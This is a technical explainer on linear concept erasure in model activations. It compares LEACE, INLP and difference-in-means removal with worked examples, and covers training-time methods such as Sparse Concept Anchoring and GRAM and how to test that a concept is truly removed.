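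Before any edit, the best probe points along $C^{-1}\delta$, which is proportional to $(1,-0.8)$, so its score is $s=x_1-0.8x_2$. The class means of $s$ are $\pm1$. Its variance within each class is $1-2(0.8)(0.8)+0.64=0.36$, so its standard deviation is 0.6. The accuracy is $\Phi(1/0.6)=\Phi(1.67)\approx95\%$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Subtracting $0.8x_2$ improves the accuracy by cancelling much of the noise in $x_1$.

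Removing the probe direction $(1,-0.8)$, which has squared length 1.64, subtracts $s\,(1,-0.8)/1.64$ from each activation. The average of $s^2$ over all sentences is $0.36+1=1.36$, so the mean squared change is $1.36/1.64\approx0.83$. The remaining activation lies along $(0.8,1)$. A new probe can use the score $0.8x_1+x_2$, which has class means $\pm0.8$ and variance $0.64+2(0.8)(0.8)+1=2.92$ within each class. Its accuracy is $\Phi(0.8/\sqrt{2.92})=\Phi(0.47)\approx68\%$. A second round of INLP would remove this direction too and reduce accuracy to 50%, but both coordinates would then be constant, and the total mean squared change would be $2+1=3.00$.

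Removing the difference in means turns $(x_1,x_2)$ into $(0,x_2)$. The remaining coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so a new probe scores 50%. The mean squared change is the variance of $x_1$, which is 2.00.

For LEACE, $q=(0.5,-0.4)$, so $q^\top x=s/2$, and the edit subtracts $(s/2)\,\delta=(s,0)$. This turns $(x_1,x_2)$ into $(0.8x_2,x_2)$. A new probe again scores 50%, and the mean squared change is the average of $s^2$, which is 1.36.

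Oracle LEACE subtracts $(1,0)$ from every plural activation and adds it to every singular one. Both classes then have mean zero, and the mean squared change is 1.00.

| Edit | Edited activation | Accuracy of a new probe | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | $(x_1,\;x_2)$ | 95% | 0 |
| Probe direction | $(0.39x_1+0.49x_2,\;0.49x_1+0.61x_2)$ | 68% | 0.83 |
| Difference-in-means | $(0,\;x_2)$ | 50% | 2.00 |
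| LEACE | $(0.8x_2,\;x_2)$ | 50% | 1.36 |
| Oracle LEACE | $(x_1\mp1,\;x_2)$ | 50% | 1.00 |

The variance of $x_1$ explains how much the last three methods remove. It totals 2, of which 1 comes from the difference between the classes, 0.64 from variation that $x_2$ predicts, and 0.36 from other variation within the classes. Difference-in-means removal deletes all of this variance. LEACE keeps the 0.64 by setting the first coordinate to $0.8x_2$, its best linear estimate from $x_2$. The oracle also keeps the 0.36, because it uses each sentence's class label to remove only the difference between the classes.

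Removing the probe direction changes the activations least, but only because it leaves part of the concept in place. Its damage of 0.83 is below the oracle's 1.00, the minimum for any edit that equalises the means, so a comparison based on damage alone would rank this eraser first.

This example is easier for linear methods than real data is. Both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, so making their means equal makes their distributions identical, and nonlinear probes also score 50%.

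### Is standard removal a special case of LEACE?

The standard way to remove a behaviour by editing activations is difference-in-means removal without the mean term, $x-d\,d^\top x$. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a special case of LEACE. The proof assumes that the activations have mean zero and covariance $I$, meaning that they vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated. The whitening matrix is then $W=I$, and the LEACE formula reduces to $x-d\,d^\top x$.

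These conditions are stricter than necessary. The two edits also coincide if the mean has no component along $\delta$ and the component of the activations along $\delta$ is uncorrelated with the components perpendicular to it, because LEACE then has nothing to fill in. Language model activations seldom meet even this weaker condition. Both edits still erase the concept completely for linear probes, but whitening reduces the damage. In the worked example, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated, the damage is 2.00 with standard removal and 1.36 with LEACE.

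If a paper's "LEACE-style" baseline leaves out whitening, the two-class version is just difference-in-means removal, and its damage scores may make LEACE look worse than it is. Other variants include whitening but change other details. For example, *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) uses a regularised covariance matrix, ignores very weak cross-covariance directions, and calls the result R-LEACE to distinguish it from the exact method.

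Gaintseva and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much whitening helps in practice, although most test switching one concept for another. Erasure subtracts enough to remove the difference between the classes, and subtracting twice as much reverses it. LEACE-Switch does this with whitening, and the standard method without. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the researchers tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness at five times the strength needed for erasure. Another language model rated, from 0 to 10, how well the outputs still expressed four unrelated concepts, such as sarcasm and mathematics. The unedited model scored 8.46, the standard method 3.11 and LEACE-Switch 8.47. LEACE-Switch also reduced toxicity from 0.371 to 0.346, while the standard method slightly increased it to 0.380. At three times the erasure strength, however, the ratings for unrelated concepts were almost the same (8.45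 for the standard method and 8.47 for LEACE-Switch).

One experiment switched horses to motorcycles in SDXL, an image generator, and measured how much pictures of other things changed. On a scale where lower is better, the change for cows was 42.7 with the standard method and 25.2 with LEACE-Switch. Pigs and dogs also changed less with LEACE-Switch, but pictures of legislators changed slightly more (28.2, compared with 24.6 for the standard method). Whitening minimises the average change to the activations, which does not guarantee a smaller change in every output.

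LEACE-Switch also turns motorcycles into horses, because it reverses the difference for both classes. In SDXL, the match between the word "motorcycle" and pictures generated from motorcycle prompts fell from 70.7 to 53.3. MidSteer avoids this with a different constraint:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f(X),Z_1)=\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z_2),$$

where $Z_1$ marks horses and $Z_2$ marks motorcycles. After the edit, activations covary with the horse label as the originals did with the motorcycle label. The motorcycle score then stayed at 70.7. If $Z_2$ is the same for every example, the right-hand side is zero and MidSteer becomes LEACE.

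### Concepts with several classes

With $k$ classes, the cross-covariance has $k$ columns. They sum to zero because the entries of each label sum to 1, and a constant has zero covariance with any variable. At most $k-1$ columns are therefore linearly independent, so LEACE, like difference-in-means removal, deletes at most $k-1$ directions. Unlike INLP, it finds them all in one step.

On the fitting data, LEACE makes the mean activation of a rare class exactly equal to the means of the other classes. As EleutherAI shows, column $j$ of the cross-covariance matrix between activations and labels equals $\mathrm{Var}(Z_j)\,\delta_j$, where $\delta_j$ is the mean activation of class $j$ minus the mean of all other examples. The column for a rare part of speech is short because $\mathrm{Var}(Z_j)$ is small, but the projection $P$ depends only on the span of the columns, not on their lengths. On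 new data, the rare class's mean will match the others less closely because it was estimated from fewer examples.

LEACE also works for numerical concepts, such as the measure of spatial extent in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*. The cross-covariance then has one column, and the eraser deletes one direction. LEACE guarantees that no linear predictor achieves a lower mean squared error than a constant.

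If a categorical concept is labeled with a single number, LEACE can miss information that a linear probe can read. If three equally common classes have labels −1, 0 and 1, and their mean activations are $a$, $-2a$ and $a$, the covariance between activation and label is zero. LEACE then leaves the activations unchanged, even though a linear probe can distinguish the middle class from the other two. If the labels had a separate column for each class, LEACE would delete the direction $a$.

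### Estimating the covariance

The covariance matrix is much harder to estimate than the class means. It has $768\times769/2=295{,}296$ distinct entries for BERT-base and about 8.4 million for LLaMA 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions.

For a two-class concept, LEACE deletes the estimated $\delta$ direction whatever the covariance, so errors in the covariance do not weaken the erasure. They make the estimate that fills in the deleted component less accurate. Errors in $\delta$ itself cause leakage on new data, as with difference-in-means.

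The problem is worst when there are fewer examples than dimensions. A linear regression can then usually fit every training label exactly, which makes $q^\top(x-\mu)$ equal to $z-p$ for every fitting example. On those examples LEACE makes the same edit as oracle LEACE, so it appears to do as little damage. On new activations the estimate of $z-p$ can be far off and the edit much larger, so researchers need to measure damage on held-out examples.

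One remedy is to estimate the covariance $\Sigma$ from more data than the cross-covariance, since $\Sigma$ requires no labels. Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 general prompts for $\Sigma$ and 1,000 for the cross-covariance. They computed $\Sigma$ once per model and reused it for every concept. This took under 30 minutes for a model with 14 billion parameters, while the cross-covariance took about a minute. An eraser fitted this way still equalises the class means in the labelled sample, but it minimises the edit to general text rather than to the labelled examples.

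Another remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix to reduce the influence of chance correlations. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* sets the amount of mixing with the standard OAS formula. For two classes, more shrinkage brings LEACE closer to difference-in-means removal, and the two methods are the same when the identity matrix fully replaces the estimated covariance.

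Even a perfectly estimated LEACE eraser is optimal only for data like those used to fit it. On activations with mean zero, variance 1 in each direction and no correlations, the LEACE eraser from the worked example causes a mean squared change of $1+0.8^2=1.64$, while difference-in-means removal causes a change of 1.00. *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* proves that on such activations LEACE always causes a mean squared change of at least 1, the change caused by deleting one direction orthogonally.

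Memory is less of an obstacle because EleutherAI's code reads the activations in batches and stores only running totals, whose size is proportional to the square of the number of dimensions. At four bytes per number, the covariance for one layer of LLaMA 7B takes about 67 megabytes. The finished eraser can be stored as just a few vectors.

### Concept scrubbing

After a concept is erased at one layer, a linear probe can still detect it at a later one. Suppose that, after erasure, one coordinate is 0 for every singular sentence and either −1 or 1, equally often, for plural ones. Both classes have mean 0. If the next layer replaces negative values with 0, as many networks do, the plural mean becomes 0.5 while the singular mean stays at 0, so a linear probe can detect number again.

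Belrose and colleagues therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer:

1. Run the labelled examples up to the input of the first layer, and fit a LEACE eraser on those activations.
2. Apply the eraser, and pass the edited activations through the layer.
3. Fit a new eraser on the activations that come out, and apply it before the next layer.
4. Continue to the last layer, storing every eraser.

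To process new text, the model applies the stored erasers in the same order, without needing labels. Belrose and colleagues' part-of-speech experiment on LLaMA 7B used this procedure.

The order of fitting matters because each edit changes the input to every later layer. After earlier edits, the class means at layer 10 may differ along directions that an eraser fitted on the original model does not remove. Fitting the erasers in sequence, each with the earlier ones in place, guarantees equal class means on the fitting data at each point where an eraser is applied.

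The concept can return between those points. In the astronomy model mentioned earlier, an erased property became almost as readable as before within one attention sub-layer. At the point of erasure, the largest remaining cross-covariance was about $2\times10^{-15}$, which is zero apart from rounding error. But *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* fitted and tested the eraser on averages over all the tokens in an input. Individual tokens could still carry the property linearly, and attention, which weights tokens unequally, could bring it back into the average. A scrubbing procedure therefore has to fit its erasers on the same kind of vectors that the model passes between layers.

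Gaintseva and colleagues also edit every layer, but they edit the output of each attention sub-layer instead of the residual stream. Because that output comes from a matrix multiplication, they can multiply the eraser into the model's weights, so the edited model runs as fast as the original. Any information about the concept that the token embeddings and other sub-layers add to the residual stream stays there, so this method does not fully scrub the stream.

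## Why fit the baselines on a control model?

Some methods change training to make a concept easy to remove. A simpler alternative is to train a model in the ordinary way and then apply a simple eraser. To compare a method with this alternative, researchers fit simple erasers to a control model trained without the change.

Fitting the baselines only to the specially trained model (the treated model) would be misleading. If the training made the concept easy to find, a simple eraser will find it too, and the method will seem to offer no advantage.

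### Sparse Concept Anchoring

Sandy Fraser and Patryk Wielopolski developed one such method in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*. They choose a direction for a concept before training, then use a few labelled examples to train the model to represent the concept along that direction. They tested the method on the colour red, using the first axis of the activation space, $v=(1,0,\dots,0)$.

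The model scales every activation $z$ to length 1. Training minimises the usual loss plus several extra terms, of which two matter most:

$$L_{\text{anchor}}=1-z\cdot v,\qquad L_{\text{anti-subspace}}=\sum_{i\in S}z_i^2.$$

The anchor loss applies only to examples labelled red. It is zero when the activation points along $v$ and grows as the angle between them increases. The anti-subspace loss applies to every example. $S$ is the set of dimensions reserved for the concept, here just the first, so this loss penalises any activation with a large first coordinate, positive or negative.

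The two losses conflict for red examples, so Fraser and Wielopolski emphasise the anti-subspace loss early in training, to clear the dimension, and the anchor loss later. Another term stops activations from bunching together. It averages $(z\cdot z')^{100}$ over pairs of examples. For a single pair, this value is 0.37 if the cosine is 0.99 but almost zero if the cosine is 0.9.

They tested the method on autoencoders, small networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Each input was a colour, written as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1, and the network compressed it to four or five numbers. About 83 of the 96,064 training examples had a red label. After training, they removed red in two ways:

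- Suppression subtracts $(z\cdot v)\,v$ from the activation. This is the same edit as removing a probe direction without the mean term, except that the researchers chose the direction in advance.
- Weight ablation permanently sets to zero the weights that write to the red dimension and read from it. The network then rescales the remaining numbers to length 1.

The unedited networks reconstructed every colour almost perfectly. The table shows how much each edit increased the mean squared error.

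| Colour | Anchor loss only: suppression | Anchor loss only: weight ablation | Dimension reserved: suppression | Dimension reserved: weight ablation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If a network turns red into middle grey, the error is 0.25, and if it produces a random colour, the expected error is 0.33. The network therefore reconstructed red about as badly as it could without systematically producing some opposite colour.

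With the anchor loss alone, weight ablation damaged cyan as much as red. The anchor loss pulls red towards the first axis but does not keep other colours off it, and the network had also used that axis for cyan, the opposite of red. Reserving the axis for red prevented this.

Cyan's score of zero under suppression is surprising. Weight ablation could harm cyan only if cyan used the first dimension, and the published formula for suppression deletes that dimension's value whatever its sign. The score suggests that the suppression code removes only positive values. The simple erasers remove both positive and negative values, so any comparison with them should account for this difference.

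Suppression can also leave a trace in an activation's length. An activation that points exactly along $v$ becomes zero, while activations perpendicular to $v$ keep their length of 1, so a nonlinear probe could recognise red by the length of its activation. Fraser and Wielopolski acknowledge a similar risk for weight ablation, because activations that lose their main component may be unusually small until the network rescales them.

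### What would a simple eraser have done?

The main experiments did not include a post-hoc eraser, so they cannot show whether anchoring was necessary. A calculation gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose an ordinary model stores the amounts of red, green and blue directly, as three coordinates. The average colour that is not red is close to middle grey, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and pure red is $(1,0,0)$. The difference in means is then about

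$$\delta=(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12).$$

Cyan is $(0,1,1)$, which differs from grey by $-\delta$. Deleting the direction of $\delta$ and keeping the mean turns both red and cyan into grey, with an error of 0.25 each. The error for each of the other corners of the colour cube, such as lime, black and white, is only $1/36\approx0.03$.

LEACE would do no better here. If the three coordinates vary independently and by the same amount, it makes the same edit as difference-in-means removal, and a least-squares probe also points along $\delta$, so all three baselines would damage cyan as much as red.

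If control autoencoders behaved like this, anchoring with a reserved dimension would be clearly better, because it removes red without harming cyan. But their activations lie on a sphere in four or five dimensions, and an ordinary network might separate red from cyan in some other way. Only an experiment on control models can show whether it does.

### What each comparison isolates

A full experiment needs the unedited scores of both models, the treated model's score after its own intervention, and both models' scores after each simple eraser. These support four comparisons:

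| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Treated and control models, both unedited | What the special training costs before anyone removes anything |
| Treated model with its own intervention, control model with probe-direction removal, difference-in-means removal or LEACE | Whether the whole method beats ordinary training followed by a simple eraser |
| Treated model with its own intervention, treated model with the simple erasers | Whether a direction chosen in advance works better than one fitted afterwards |
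| Treated and control models, both with the same simple eraser | Whether the special training makes the concept easier to remove |

The second comparison is the one that matters most to someone deciding whether to use the method. The last two explain its result. Let $F_T$ be the fall in the treated model's score after an edit, and $F_C$ the fall in the control model's score. Then

$$F_T(\text{own})-F_C(\text{LEACE})=\big[F_T(\text{own})-F_T(\text{LEACE})\big]+\big[F_T(\text{LEACE})-F_C(\text{LEACE})\big].$$

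The first bracket is the benefit of the method's own intervention, and the second is that of its training. Suppose the method's own intervention lowers accuracy on red items by 80 points, and LEACE lowers it by 78 points in the treated model and 50 in the control model. The method's advantage is 30 points, of which 28 come from training. A researcher who tested LEACE only on the treated model would see an advantage of 2 points and might conclude that anchoring had little benefit.

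Sparse Concept Anchoring could easily produce this pattern. If red activations lie along $v$ and the others average to nearly zero, the difference in means is close to $v$. Difference-in-means removal then makes nearly the same edit as suppression. In that case the training would be useful, but the user would not need to know the direction in advance.

The same four comparisons apply to collateral damage. One method can remove more of a concept than another but also cause more damage, so a researcher should compare removal at similar levels of damage.

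### Matching the two models

The treated and control models need the same architecture, starting weights, and training data in the same order. Researchers usually match the starting weights and data order by giving both models the same random seed.

The control model should omit only the changes that the claim is about. Sparse Concept Anchoring anchors a concept, scales activations to length 1, and adds a term that spreads them out. A control for the anchor alone should keep the scaling and the spreading term, while a control for the full method should omit all three.

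Results can vary widely between seeds, so how researchers select a model matters. Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks for each design and reported detailed results for one of the best. They ranked networks partly by selectivity, which measures how closely the increase in a colour's error follows its similarity to red. For weight ablation with a reserved dimension, selectivity was 0.98 in the chosen network but averaged 0.86 across all 60, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Comparing the best of 60 treated networks with a single control network would favour the treated one. Pairing the networks by seed and reporting the average difference is safer.

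Both sides should also have the same number of labels. The simple erasers can manage with few in this setting. Because the activations have length 1, their total variance is at most 1, so the mean of 83 independent red activations typically misses the true mean by no more than $1/\sqrt{83}\approx0.11$. The researcher can treat the unlabelled examples as "not red", even though a few of them are red. If a fraction $\epsilon$ are red, and the labelled examples are typical of red ones, the estimated difference in means is

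$$\mu_1-\big[(1-\epsilon)\mu_0+\epsilon\mu_1\big]=(1-\epsilon)(\mu_1-\mu_0),$$

where $\mu_1$ is the mean for red and $\mu_0$ the mean for everything else. The estimate is slightly too short but points in the right direction.

With a post-hoc method, researchers can collect more labels after training and fit the eraser again. A comparison that gives every method the same number of labels leaves out this advantage. Fitting a second version of each baseline with all available labels would show how much the extra labels help.

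The edits to the two models have to cover the same layers and token positions. If the treated model's intervention deletes a direction at every layer, a LEACE eraser at one layer of the control model is too weak a baseline, and concept scrubbing is fairer. If each method edits only one layer, the best layer may differ between the models, so the researcher should search the same set of layers in both, using data that is not in the final test.

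Evaluators should test both models on the same items and measure each model's drop in accuracy from its own unedited score. Suppose the eraser lowers the control model's accuracy on items without red from 98% to 95%, and the intervention lowers the treated model's from 96% to 95%. Comparing only the final scores would hide that the eraser did 3 points of damage and the intervention only 1. The special training had already lowered the treated model's accuracy by the other 2 points, as the unedited scores show.

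### Anchoring in transformers

Fraser has since applied Sparse Concept Anchoring to small transformers trained on colour-mixing equations such as "red + blue = purple". Each of the 216 colours in the vocabulary is a single token that carries no information about how the colour looks. The un-anchored models still learned to mix pairs of colours that never appeared together in training, and a linear probe could recover the amounts of red, green and blue from the token embeddings. This makes the earlier calculation relevant, since a linear eraser for red might well affect cyan in these models too.

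The labels were sparse and imprecise, as they would be for a concept such as deception in ordinary text. Each label applied to a whole equation and didn't identify which token was red. Equations with pure red were labelled only 8% of the time, and equations with similar colours were sometimes labelled too. About 0.12% of training lines had a label.

With the anchor loss alone, red moved to the chosen direction, but the other colours moved with it. Even the "+" and "=" tokens in red equations pointed towards that direction. Adding the anti-subspace loss separated the colours again. Fraser also changed the anchor loss to concentrate on whichever token in a labelled equation was already closest to the anchor, which mostly confined the effect to the red token.

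In the comparison between unedited models, all the anchored models had accuracy within 0.02 of the un-anchored ones, which suggests that anchoring one concept does little harm to accuracy in this setting. By September 2026, however, Fraser had not reported any attempt to remove red from the transformers. There also appear to be no later results from fitting probe-direction removal, difference-in-means removal or LEACE to the un-anchored models, so the other three comparisons are still missing.

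The case for expecting anchoring to win depends on how ordinary models store concepts. In *SCA2*, the code repository for the transformer project, GitHub user z0u argues that if a model spreads a concept over several redundant directions, a post-hoc search may miss some of them. This is a reasonable objection to removing a single probe direction, but a weaker one to LEACE, which on its fitting data misses only nonlinear traces and copies at other tokens or layers.

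Anchoring does not rule out such copies either. If a red activation has a cosine of 0.95 with the anchor, the part perpendicular to the anchor has length $\sqrt{1-0.95^2}\approx0.31$. Suppression leaves that part in place, and it might contain enough information to identify red.

z0u also argues that anchoring makes side effects predictable before anyone carries out the edit. Suppression changes an activation by a squared distance of $\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is its angle to the anchor, and in the chosen autoencoder the reconstruction error closely followed this formula. But a researcher can also calculate how far difference-in-means removal or LEACE will move each activation in a control model. Anchoring may have the advantage that unrelated concepts lie nearly perpendicular to the chosen direction and so hardly move.

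### Gradient routing and GRAM

Gradient routing controls where a model stores what it learns by restricting which weights each training example can change. For example, biology texts might update only a small part of the network, which developers can later delete. Unlike Sparse Concept Anchoring, which adds terms to the loss to shape activations, gradient routing leaves the loss unchanged. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning.

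Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used gradient routing to build language models with removable knowledge. Their method, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), came out of a collaboration between AE Studio and the AI company Anthropic. It adds several small modules to each of the transformer's feed-forward layers, one for each restricted subject, beside a larger core module. Training works as follows:

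1. For a text on a restricted subject, the core module and that subject's module both help to predict the next token. Training always updates the subject's module but updates the core weights only some of the time.
2. For a general text, training always updates the core weights. It sometimes switches on a random subject module as well, so that the model works with or without it.
3. After training, developers delete the modules for subjects that a particular user should not have access to.

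Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio. Their control model is an ordinary model trained on all the data. They find the point in its training at which it had the same loss as the tested model, then divide the amount of training up to that point by the length of the full run. A ratio of 0.6 means the tested model predicts the text as well as the control model did after 60% of its training. The control model scores 1 by definition.

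In their first experiment, they trained 26-million-parameter transformers on children's stories covering 48 topics. They gave four topics their own modules and trained each kind of model with three random seeds. They chose module sizes so that GRAM used as many parameters for each prediction as the ordinary model. Otherwise, an advantage for GRAM could have come simply from using more parameters.

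The second experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Roland and colleagues also compared GRAM with MaxEnt, a post-hoc unlearning method. They then fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from the removed subject to see how easily the knowledge came back. The MaxEnt model recovered almost to the level of the ordinary model, while the GRAM model stayed much lower.

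Sparse Concept Anchoring still needs a comparison like the one between GRAM and MaxEnt. That comparison does not show how GRAM would perform against LEACE, because MaxEnt changes weights while LEACE edits activations. The experiments also measure how well a model predicts specialist text, not whether a probe can read a concept from its activations.

Roland and colleagues also tested another training-time method. They trained a model without the specialist texts, then added each subject back with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. Deleting those weights removed knowledge about as well as deleting GRAM's modules. GRAM did better when several subjects were active together, because the LoRA additions interfered with one another. Anthropic describes the GRAM results as preliminary and has not used the method in any of its production models.

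### A model trained without the concept's data

Roland and colleagues also trained models without the restricted data, called data-filtered models, to show how much removal one could reasonably hope for.

For the children's stories, filtering used five models. One was trained on the 44 general topics alone, and the other four were each trained on those topics plus one of the remaining topics. GRAM came close to all five with a single training run. Its compute ratio averaged 0.95 on the topics it was supposed to keep, against 0.96 for filtering, and was 0.94 on the general topics, against 0.96 for filtering.

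The filtered models also show why a removal score of zero is the wrong target. In the version that kept stories about alien encounters, the compute ratio for stories about deadlines was 0.65, even though its training data contained none. It had learned most of the grammar and vocabulary it needed from other stories. GRAM scored 0.61 on the same topic. A score below the filtered model's is not necessarily better, since the method may also have removed knowledge that other topics provide.

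From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM stayed close to filtering, and both fell further behind the ordinary model on virology as size increased. Larger filtered models were still better at virology than smaller ones, so the ceiling has to come from a filtered model of the same size.

Filtering provides a ceiling only if the labels are complete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Data Filtering* that even a small amount of mislabelled text could teach a model a dangerous capability. Roland and colleagues tested a severe case by removing the labels from half of the data. Filtering treated all unlabelled text as general text, so the filtered models learned from many specialist documents. GRAM kept all its modules switched on for unlabelled text, so the relevant module could learn from it. Deleting that module then removed much more knowledge than filtering did. GRAM therefore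 beat an imperfectly filtered model, but the proper ceiling would still be a model trained without any of the specialist documents.

To evaluate concept erasure, a researcher could train probes on a filtered model's activations. Their accuracy would show how much of the concept a model learns from other data, and an eraser that leaves about the same amount works roughly as well as filtering. This comparison works better for some concepts than for others. In the colour-mixing transformers, removing every equation with red from the training data would leave the "red" token without any learned meaning. An autoencoder trained without red might still reconstruct it fairly well by extrapolating from orange and pink, so weight ablation could remove more than filtering does.

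## How is it tested that the concept is gone, and how do the simple methods score?

The standard test is to train a new linear probe on the erased activations and score it on examples that weren't used to fit the eraser or the probe. The new probe predicts the concept much less accurately when the eraser equalises the class means than when it deletes the old probe's direction.

### Why train a new probe?

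Deleting a probe's direction always makes that probe fail, so its failure is no evidence of what remains. In the earlier worked example, the old probe would have fallen to 50% accuracy while a new one reached 68%.

The old probe can also fail when an edit removes nothing at all. Suppose an edit reflects each activation about the mean along the probe's direction $u$:

$$x'=x-2u\,u^\top(x-\mu).$$

If the probe's threshold lies at the mean, every score changes sign, and a probe that was right 95% of the time is now wrong 95% of the time. A new probe with reversed weights is right 95% of the time again. More generally, any edit of the form $h'=m+A(h-m)$ with an invertible matrix $A$ preserves everything a linear probe could use, because

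$$w\cdot(h-m)=(A^{-\top}w)\cdot(h'-m).$$

Razdan and Balamurugan tested an edit of this kind, a soft filter that shrinks some directions without deleting any. New probes had a balanced accuracy of 0.893 before and after filtering. This is a mild test because the filter barely changed the activations.

A probe may miss a concept that is still present because it uses the wrong direction. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent whether an answer is correct. Probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on another dataset, HaluEval (0.5 is chance). The researchers had not erased anything, and new probes trained on HaluEval reached about 0.98 or higher.

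### Why split the data three ways?

LEACE and difference-in-means removal make the class means exactly equal on the examples used for fitting. A linear probe trained on those examples therefore cannot learn the concept, even if most of it remains in other examples.

The earlier example about the number of labels shows how large the gap can be. With 768 dimensions and 100 examples per class, the estimated difference in means had an error of length 3.9, against a true length of 2. The error is nearly perpendicular to the true difference, so the cosine between the estimated and true directions is about

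$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2+3.9^2}}\approx0.45.$$

Deleting the estimated direction leaves a difference of length $2\sqrt{1-0.45^2}\approx1.8$. The accuracy of the best possible linear probe falls only from 84% to 81%, but testing with a probe trained on the eraser's own examples would make it seem that nothing was left. When the direction is estimated from 10,000 examples per class, the best probe's accuracy falls to 58%. Real activations usually vary along fewer directions, which makes the difference easier to estimate.

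The probe also needs its own test set, because with thousands of dimensions and few examples, it can fit its training labels by chance.

Razdan and Balamurugan's experiment uses a split that avoids both problems. They used two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of the seven persona traits mentioned earlier, they had five pairs of instructions, one asking for the trait and one for its opposite, and 20 questions. Combining them gave 200 labelled activations per model and trait, each averaged over up to 50 generated tokens. They divided these as follows:

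1. They fitted the eraser on 120 activations.
2. They applied it to another 40, and used those to train a new logistic probe and choose its settings.
3. They tested the probe on the last 40, also after erasure.

Every activation was in the test set once over five rotations of the groups. All ten activations for a question stayed in the same group, so the probe was never tested on a question it had been trained on.

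### What do LEACE and INLP leave behind?

The table shows results averaged over the three models and seven traits. Relative change is the mean squared change to the activations, divided by their mean squared distance from the mean. The last accuracy column comes from a second split, which held out instructions instead of questions.

| Edit | Directions removed | Balanced accuracy, new questions | AUROC, new questions | Relative change, new questions | Balanced accuracy, new instructions |
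|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.88 |
| LEACE | 1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| INLP | 1 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| INLP | 2 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| INLP | 4 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| INLP | 8 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| INLP | 16 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| INLP | 20 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Random | 1 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
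| Random | 20 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.88 |

One round of INLP, which is the same as removing a single probe direction, changed the activations as much as LEACE did but left far more of the trait readable. INLP needed 20 rounds to match LEACE, and by then it had changed the activations about seven times as much.

Removing one random direction changed the activations only about a quarter as much as LEACE did. But the size of the change alone cannot explain LEACE's result, because removing 20 random directions caused a much larger change and left the traits almost as readable as before.

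LEACE's score of 0.66 is consistent with its guarantee. Razdan and Balamurugan fitted each eraser on only 60 examples per class, in models with between 1,536 and 4,096 dimensions, so the estimated means were probably some way off. Fitting the eraser on more data should reduce the leakage. Training the new probe on more data could raise the score, since a probe trained on 40 examples may miss some of the remaining information.

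They did not test difference-in-means removal, which should score about the same as LEACE on these two-class concepts.

### How should one read a leakage score?

Chance accuracy depends on how common each class is. If 90% of sentences are singular, a probe that always answers "singular" is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class. The same probe would score 50%, the average of 100% on singular sentences and 0% on plural ones.

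Accuracy also depends on the probe's threshold, while AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks examples. Suppose a probe gives singular sentences scores between 1 and 2 and plural ones scores between 2 and 3. With a threshold of 0, it labels every sentence plural, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, and a leakage test that reported only accuracy would miss the concept. Its AUROC is 1, because every plural sentence scores higher than every singular one.

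An AUROC well below 0.5 is not a sign of successful erasure either, because reversing the probe's scores turns an AUROC of 0.18 into 0.82.

Linear guardedness is defined in terms of loss, so a test of it should report loss as well. Razdan and Balamurugan found that LEACE raised the probe's log loss by 0.41 more than removing one random direction did, and that 20 rounds of INLP raised it by 0.38 more than removing 20 random directions did. For comparison, a constant guess on balanced classes has a log loss of $\ln 2\approx0.69$.

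Small test sets make all these scores noisy. If a probe's true accuracy is 50%, its measured accuracy on 40 independent examples will fall between about 35% and 65% in 95% of cases. With 200 examples, the range narrows to 43–57%.

Razdan and Balamurugan used a bootstrap that resamples whole questions, because examples that share a question are not independent and treating them as independent would understate the uncertainty. They estimated that LEACE lowered balanced accuracy by 0.23 more than the random control did, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.25. For 20 rounds of INLP, the estimate was 0.22, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.24. The intervals are narrow partly because the estimates pool 21 combinations of model and trait, and they do not describe how much results would vary with other traits or models.

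### Does the erasure transfer to new templates?

An eraser may remove the wording used to elicit a concept instead of the concept itself. To check for this, Razdan and Balamurugan repeated their test, fitting the eraser on three of the five instruction pairs, training the probe on a fourth and testing it on the fifth.

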